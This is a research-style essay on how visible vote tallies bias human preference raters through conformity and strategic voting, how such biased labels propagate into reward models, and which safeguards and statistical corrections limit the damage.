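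Each rater would compare a single pair, pick the best of four, or rate responses on a scale with an averaged score. For half the raters in each format, the instructions would include a true statement that the labels will train a chatbot other people will use. The other half would get the same instructions without that statement. If raters vote strategically, the statement should strengthen the strategic patterns in the table. There is no obvious reason for it to strengthen conformity, and it might weaken conformity because raters who care about the model may read more carefully. Raters should receive a flat fee, and no bonus or quality check should depend on agreement.

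Each rater should stay in one group throughout, because habits can persist after they stop being useful, as they did in the ultimatum experiments. The raters should also come from several countries. *Culture and Social Influence* (Chaves, 2023) cites surveys and laboratory experiments suggesting that people in more individualistic cultures are less inclined to conform. Chaves tested this on restaurant reviews by using Tripadvisor's rounding of displayed averages, which can make restaurants with nearly identical ratings appear half a star apart. A rating project that already shows rounded averages and can't run an experiment could use the same method.

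Raters who learn from the tally and raters who only want to fit in both move towards the leader, so their votes alone don't distinguish them. Researchers could ask some raters, after they vote, which response they would want for themselves, and promise that the answer won't count. A rater who has changed her mind should name the response she voted for, while one who was fitting in might name a different one. These answers may be unreliable, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, which suggests that people can accept a choice as their own just because it is on record. Some raters who were only fitting in would probably also name the response they voted for, and researchers would then overestimate how much raters had learned.

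### How many raters it would take

Suppose raters agree with the leader of a pair 60% of the time when they can't see the tally, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of independent labels needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

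The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and represent the two standards. The second bracket measures how much the votes vary by chance.

Labels from the same rater are not independent. Some people follow a tally habitually and others ignore it, so a rater's twentieth label reveals less than the first label from somebody new. If each rater supplies m labels, and any two labels from one rater have a correlation of ρ, the researchers have to multiply the total by:

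1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each rater gives 20 labels and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 2.9 times as many labels as it would if all labels were independent. That comes to about 1,024 labels, or about 51 raters, per group.

| Correlation between one rater's labels | Labels per group | Raters per group, at 20 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 688 | 34 |
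| 0.1 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 1,694 | 85 |

Recruiting more raters works better than asking each rater for more labels. At a correlation of 0.1, collecting 100 labels from each rater would reduce the number of raters needed only from 51 to 38, while raising the total number of labels to about 3,850. At least 35 raters would be needed no matter how many labels each one gave.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a pilot study would have to check it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that raters' labels shift with their state while working. If so, 20 labels from a tired rater in one afternoon would be more correlated than 20 from the same rater over a week, and it would be worth spreading them out. Labels on the same item are also correlated. Using the same items in every group, and many items with a few votes each, would keep a few unusual items from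 deciding the result.

Testing three formats, each with and without a tally and with and without a stake, requires 12 groups. At 51 raters per group, that is 612 raters and about 12,000 labels. The labels would cost roughly $12,000 at Lambert's lower figure of a dollar per judgement, which a developer that buys preference data in bulk could easily afford.

That would be enough to detect conformity of the size assumed here, but detecting strategy takes more labels. Detecting a rise in the runner-up's share from 35% to 41%, as in the example with four responses, takes about 940 independent labels per group, or 137 raters. Those labels also have to come from close contests, and with the shares in that example, only about one random draw in five puts A and B a single vote apart with C and D too far behind to win. The researchers could collect five times as many labels or show close tallies more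 often than they would occur by chance. The second option needs fewer labels, but the tallies would no longer be a fair sample of opinion, and Boukouras and colleagues' results suggest that telling raters so wouldn't fully correct for it.

The effect of the stake is even harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose the tally raises agreement from 60% to 70% without a stake and from 60% to 75% with one. Detecting the extra five points would take about 400 raters in each of the four groups. An experiment with 51 per group could easily miss a real effect of the stake, and the result would look like evidence against strategic voting.

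### Testing the models as well as the votes

A change in the votes matters to a developer only if it changes what a model learns, so the last stage would train a separate reward model on the labels from each group. This stage would need more data than the earlier ones, because a thousand labels can reveal a shift in voting but are a small training set compared with the roughly 40,000 items in HelpSteer3-Preference.

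The closest precedent, *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016), didn't involve AI. It used two short online courses, in programming and art, with 1,211 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers wrote explanations of the answers to course questions. Others voted for the explanations they thought were good, and were randomly assigned to see earlier votes or not. A third group then tried to learn from the two top-voted explanations for each question, without seeing the vote counts.

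Seeing the vote counts didn't lead voters to choose worse explanations. Learners reported significantly more progress with explanations chosen by voters who had seen the counts than with those chosen by voters who hadn't. Their test scores were also higher on average, though not significantly. Professors graded the two selections about equally.

This is the best experimental evidence that a tally can help people choose between pieces of writing, but the comparison had two flaws. Voters who could see the counts also saw the explanations sorted by popularity, while the others saw them in random order. Position alone can sway votes, as it did in Hogg and Lerman's experiment. Each course also had only one group of 25 voters with hidden counts, against three groups with visible counts, so an unlucky choice by that one group would have affected everyone who learned from it. Celis and colleagues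 allowed for differences between runs in their analysis, but one run per course is little evidence of how people vote when counts are hidden. A version of the experiment for reward models should randomize the order of responses in every condition and train several models per condition on separate sets of votes.

The design is still worth copying, because the people who judged the outcome hadn't seen the votes. Reward models should likewise all be tested on the same set of ratings, from new people who have seen no tally. Test votes from the group whose votes trained a model would share any distortion in the training data. *Aligning to Illusions* found that reward models learned from unstable labels with no visible change in the standard measures of performance. Blind raters could also compare the responses that each model picks as best, a check like the one Fein and colleagues ran with new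 stories.

The drawback of drawing every tally from blind votes is that nobody in the experiment would see a vote that was itself a response to a tally, so early accidents couldn't compound as they do when raters follow one another. The design measures how strongly one person reacts, which separates the motives, but it would understate the damage in a project where each rater sees all earlier votes. Measuring the full effect would require additional groups whose members rate the same items one after another, repeated several times from scratch, with a reward model trained on each run.

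## How much of the bias reaches the reward model, and what limits it

No one has yet trained reward models on labels from raters who could see a running tally, so estimates of the damage have to rely on arithmetic and on experiments with other label errors. A tally can cause both random errors, which reward models tolerate well, and errors that consistently favour the same kind of response, which they tolerate badly.

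### From copied votes to a reward score

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer B, and that 70% of raters vote sincerely while the other 30% copy whichever response is leading. If A takes an early lead and keeps it, A gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 72% of the later votes. If B takes the lead and keeps it, A gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

| | A's share | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Multiplier on the odds of A over B (β = 5) |
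|---|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | 60% | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| A leads early | 72% | 0.94 | 112 |
| B leads early | 42% | −0.32 | 0.2 |

The raters and responses are the same in every row. If A leads, the reward model learns the raters' real preference for A too strongly. If B leads, training favours B, even though most raters like it less. Keeping only the majority label removes the first error but not the second.

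### Why more raters don't fix it

More votes reduce chance error but not this bias, because each new rater is as likely to copy as the last one. If B stays ahead, A's share settles at 42% however many raters vote. Suppose the first vote fixes the lead and 101 raters vote after it. If they vote blind, the majority chooses B about 2% of the time. If three in ten copy the first vote, the majority chooses B about 38% of the time, mostly when the first rater chose B. In a real tally the lead can change, so 38% is probably too high, but adding raters would not bring it down to 2%.

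*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* separates bias from a second problem, the loss of information when votes are correlated. Its example uses illustrative numbers and concerns raters under psychological strain, not vote tallies. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises one response's share of those labels by 15 percentage points, the response's overall share rises by 3 points. Correlation among the strained raters' votes makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

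The loss of information depends on how much raters copy. Under the usual formula for correlated labels, five votes with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent votes, or two when ρ is 0.375. In the example where everyone sees the same first vote, the correlation is the square of the copying rate. If 30% of raters copy, the correlation is 0.09 and five votes are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones. About 61% would have to copy before five votes were equivalent to only two. Large panels lose far more. With 30% copying, a hundred votes are equivalent to about ten.

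### Which errors cancel between items

A reward model applies the same learned patterns to responses on every item, so accidental leads on different items can offset each other.

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of one concise and one long response, and 60% of raters prefer the concise one every time. As before, the first vote fixes the lead and 30% of later raters copy it, so the result depends on who votes first.

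| Who casts the first vote | Pairs in which the concise response leads | Its average share of later votes | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater drawn at random | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quick raters, most of whom like long responses | 20% | 48% | −0.08 |
| Quick raters, most of whom like concise responses | 90% | 69% | 0.80 |

In the first row, the vote shares are wrong on every pair, at either 72% or 42%, but they average exactly 60%, so a reward model that learns one general rule about length would learn the right one. In practice the errors would cancel less completely, because a large network can also fit peculiarities of individual items, and a developer who first converts the votes to majority labels discards the shares that would have balanced.

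In the second row the errors have a common cause. The raters who happen to vote first like long answers, the tally sways later raters the same way, and the reward model learns a slight preference for length that most raters don't share. Something similar could happen on a forum, where early posts tend to lead because more people see them. If early posts are also shorter or more flippant than later ones, a reward model could learn to score short, flippant answers higher. Stanford's SHP dataset has some protection against this because it accepts a pair only if the later comment wins.

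### What reward models do with random errors

If errors are equally likely in both directions, they pull every split towards 50:50 but don't change which response is ahead unless at least half the labels are wrong. Randomly reversing 20% of labels, for example, turns a 60:40 split into 56:44 and shrinks the score gap from 0.41 to 0.24.

*Aligning to Illusions* describes two reward models trained on about 160,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, after the experimenters had reversed up to half of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between better and worse responses shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

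In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted graded labels instead. They replaced some of the grades in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to +3, with random ones. The middle column below is a rough conversion, since a random grade lands on the wrong side of zero three times in seven. The last column gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

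| Grades replaced | Labels then favouring the wrong response | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% (as many favour the right one) | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving every grade one step up or down, which left accuracy at 84.6%. They call this a "systematic shift", but the direction was random each time, so the result doesn't show the effect of a tally that moves grades towards the leader.

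Other experiments broadly agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong, although the models became less confident. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance once half the labels were randomly reversed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% were wrong. The predicted improvement with scale still appeared, though the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to show clearly when labels are noisy.

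This is good evidence that tallies are mostly harmless, provided the errors they cause are random. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the labels in existing preference datasets may be wrong, so a few more random errors would add little to the large number that reward models already tolerate.

Errors concentrated on close pairs are a worrying exception. *Aligning to Illusions* nearly destroyed the reward signal by reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Tallies may bias labels on the close pairs, because people seem to follow a leader most readily when they find the options hard to separate, as French voters did with two candidates from the same camp. However, a tally would reverse only some of those labels, and only where the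 less popular response got ahead first.

### What happens when the errors share a direction

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a bias and traced it into a language model. They signed every response in a public dataset with a first name that American readers associate with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters, programmed to favor some of the names, then voted. Before training, the language model signed with each group of names about equally often.

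On pairs that differed only in the racial association of the name, the favoured name won about 67% of the votes. After training, the model used names from the favoured group 99% of the time. For gender bias, on which the simulated raters agreed more, the figure was 96%. Ferrara and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO and reward model training both use the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model would probably absorb the bias too, but the percentages could differ.

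A bias in the votes doesn't always grow this much. In MultiPref, which used human raters, longer responses and those with formatting such as headings and lists each won about 73% of the relevant comparisons. After training, the smaller of two models wrote answers a third longer, up from 289 to 385 tokens (short pieces of text), but its use of formatting barely changed. So a tally's effect on a model can't be inferred directly from its effect on the votes.

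Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain part of the difference. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their algebra applies to any feature a response either has or lacks. Under light training, a feature becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's responses that had the feature before training. This product is largest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The signatures in *BA-DPO* started near one half, where a bias can change their frequency the most.

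Shapira and colleagues then had public reward models score answers to questions containing a user's mistake. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest. The experiment links reward scores to behaviour but doesn't trace the scores back to particular raters, so the claim that biased labels caused the scores rests on the theory.

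In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who gave very different scores to similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, a figure that is now widely repeated.

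That figure shows that the choice of raters can move labels in one direction, but not that 18.6% of the original labels were wrong, since a rater who scores every prompt 100 would look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

None of these experiments on reward models and language models involved a tally, so the 99%, the 18.6% and the accuracy figures all concern other label errors. Eickhoff's study appears to be the only one to compare systems trained on labels collected with tallies to systems trained on blind labels. Its search rankers did worse when trained on the tally labels.

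### Safeguards and what they cost

The safeguards below act on different motives. Some keep the tally from affecting votes, while others only limit or repair the damage.

| Safeguard | Strategic voting | Learning from others | Fitting in or saving effort | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tally | Removes the information it needs | Prevents it | Leaves nothing to copy | Some useful second thoughts |
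| Take a blind vote, then show the tally | Protects the first vote | Keeps it, in the second vote | Protects the first vote | More time per item |
| Log what each rater saw | Makes it easier to detect | Makes it measurable | Makes it measurable | Storage and privacy |
| Vary who votes first | Little effect | Stops one group from leading the rest | Stops one group from leading the rest | Slower scheduling |
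| Correct the labels statistically | Needs its own formula | Removes it, even when it helped | Removes much of it | Detailed logs and varied tallies |
| Peer-prediction payments | Weak against raters with a cause | Requires blind rating | Rewards careful, honest answers | Up to six times as many comparisons |

Hiding the tally is the obvious choice for commissioned ratings, because it takes almost no effort and works whatever the raters' motive. It doesn't make raters diligent, though. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, raters will drift towards answering at random to save effort. Developers therefore still need some check on quality, although random answers are the kind of error that harms reward models least. Forums can't hide scores so easily, because readers use them to find good posts, and nobody can hide scores from people who have already voted.

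Asking raters to vote before they see the tally, and again afterwards, suits questions of fact, where other raters may have noticed something they missed. Dana would record her choice of C, see that nine people had not chosen it, and then decide whether to change her vote. The developer would keep both answers. If the second look adds 30 seconds to a three-minute comparison, labour costs rise by about a sixth. Only the first answer is protected from strategy and conformity, so training on the second reintroduces the bias.

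Varying who votes first can reduce the bias even when as many raters copy as before. In the example with concise and long responses, it moves the dataset from the second row of the table to the first, and the average share returns from 48% to 60%. However, items then have to wait for a particular rater instead of going to whoever is free.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

Some corrections assume the wrong kind of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for labels that flip at random with a known probability ε. In terms of vote shares, it amounts to:

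corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The formula undoes the pull towards 50:50, and it fails at ε = 0.5, where the denominator is zero. It can increase the error when raters copy votes. If B led and copying left A with a 42% share instead of its true 60%, a correction with ε = 0.15 lowers A's share further, to 39%.

A log of what each rater saw allows a better correction. Suppose the log covers many similar pairs, and responses like A received 72% of votes when they were ahead and 42% when they were behind. If some raters copy the leader and the rest vote sincerely, the copying rate is the difference, 30%. The other 70% of votes are sincere, and dividing 42% by 70% shows that responses like A received 60% of them. Real raters would copy more readily when the lead was larger, so a developer would need to estimate a copying rate for each size of lead. The method also treats every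 vote that followed the leader as an error, even if the rater had learned something from the tally. Strategic votes in a best-of-four task would need a separate calculation, because they can go to the runner-up.

Ferrara and colleagues use a related correction. They add a number to the Bradley–Terry formula for how much raters favour a feature the developer has named, so that the bias isn't counted as quality. This removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the extra length in the MultiPref experiment. Methods designed for groups of raters who disagree did much worse, and one removed only 4–18% of the shift towards the favoured names. Such methods would probably fail with a tally too, since it makes raters agree.

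The correction is fundamentally limited because someone has to decide how much of a preference counts as bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't show whether all raters share a liking for long answers or long answers are really better, because both explanations predict the same votes. The effect of a tally is easier to deal with because a response's length is fixed, while the same response can lead for one rater and trail for another. With enough variety in what raters saw, a developer could separate the effect of being ahead from the response's quality, but this would be impossible if every rater saw the same leader.

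Correcting for one named bias can also leave others untouched. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a correction for length can redirect training towards related features, such as flattery or a confident tone. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) proposes limiting what the reward model can learn, by building its score from a written list of criteria. The model is then less likely to learn a bias that depends on something outside the list, but a tally that led raters to favour a listed quality, such as thoroughness, would still bias it.

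Developers can also search for individual bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed 6.56% of training labels to favour longer responses in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering ones in another. They then estimated how much each label increased a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. This method ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing.

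On the original data, people who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and the rest ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random 100. The method is therefore useful for deciding which items to rate again, but too crude for deleting labels automatically. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data and target the bias in question. A developer looking for tally errors would need blind votes on items where a weaker response had taken an early lead.

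All of these methods work better with records that developers often lack. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, logs of what raters saw earlier and how they received their tasks are usually missing, and even rater identities are not reliably available. Recording the tally on the screen, the rater's identity and the time would add only a few numbers per vote. Privacy is a bigger concern, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating estimates of each person's bias as personal data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items to check whether raters give the same answer twice. Hiding the tally on the repeats would also show which raters had been following it. Repeating one item in twenty adds 5% to the cost.

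### Paying for honest answers

A simple bonus for agreeing with others rewards copying once raters can see the votes. Peer prediction schemes also pay raters by comparing their answers, but in a way that rewards honesty when nobody knows the right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists peer prediction among the tools for collecting feedback. Some older versions, such as the Bayesian truth serum, also ask people to predict others' answers. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for pairwise comparisons that needs only the comparisons themselves.

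Suppose Dana compares A with B, Eli compares C with B, and Fay compares C with A. If Dana prefers A, that suggests A is good and B is not, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. The scheme therefore pays her 5 cents for choosing A if Eli prefers C to B, and takes 5 cents if he prefers B. She also gains 5 cents if Fay prefers A to C and loses 5 cents if Fay prefers C. If Dana chooses B, the gains and losses are swapped.

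If Dana prefers A and thinks Eli and Fay each have a 60% chance of answering in A's favour, an honest answer earns her 2 cents on average and a false one loses her 2 cents. If all three click on the first response without reading, Eli's answer gains Dana 5 cents and Fay's loses her 5 cents, so she earns nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each rater's best choice when the others are honest, and that no other strategy shared by all the raters pays more.

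The proof assumes that each rater forms a judgement privately, and a visible tally breaks that assumption. If Dana prefers B but sees that five earlier raters chose A, she will expect Eli and Fay to favour A too, and choosing A will pay better. The scheme then rewards copying, much as a plain agreement bonus does, so it has to be combined with blind rating. Even then, raters with unusual tastes may earn more by guessing.

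The scheme also needs comparisons with a third response, but most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Adding the missing comparisons can make the total up to six times as large. Chen and colleagues tested the incentives on an existing dataset of sushi preferences and found that honesty still paid better, although the data didn't fit their assumptions perfectly. The people in that dataset weren't responding to the payments, so the test doesn't show whether paid raters would understand or trust the scheme. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that payments that reward effort may be unfair to people with little time or experience.

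Payments of this size would do little to stop a campaigner. In the example, each false answer costs the rater 4 cents compared with an honest one, so misreporting 500 labels costs $20. Someone who wants a chatbot to distrust a certain newspaper might be willing to pay that. Capping each person's influence on the result, as Kleine Buening and colleagues' median algorithm does, would work better against such a rater.
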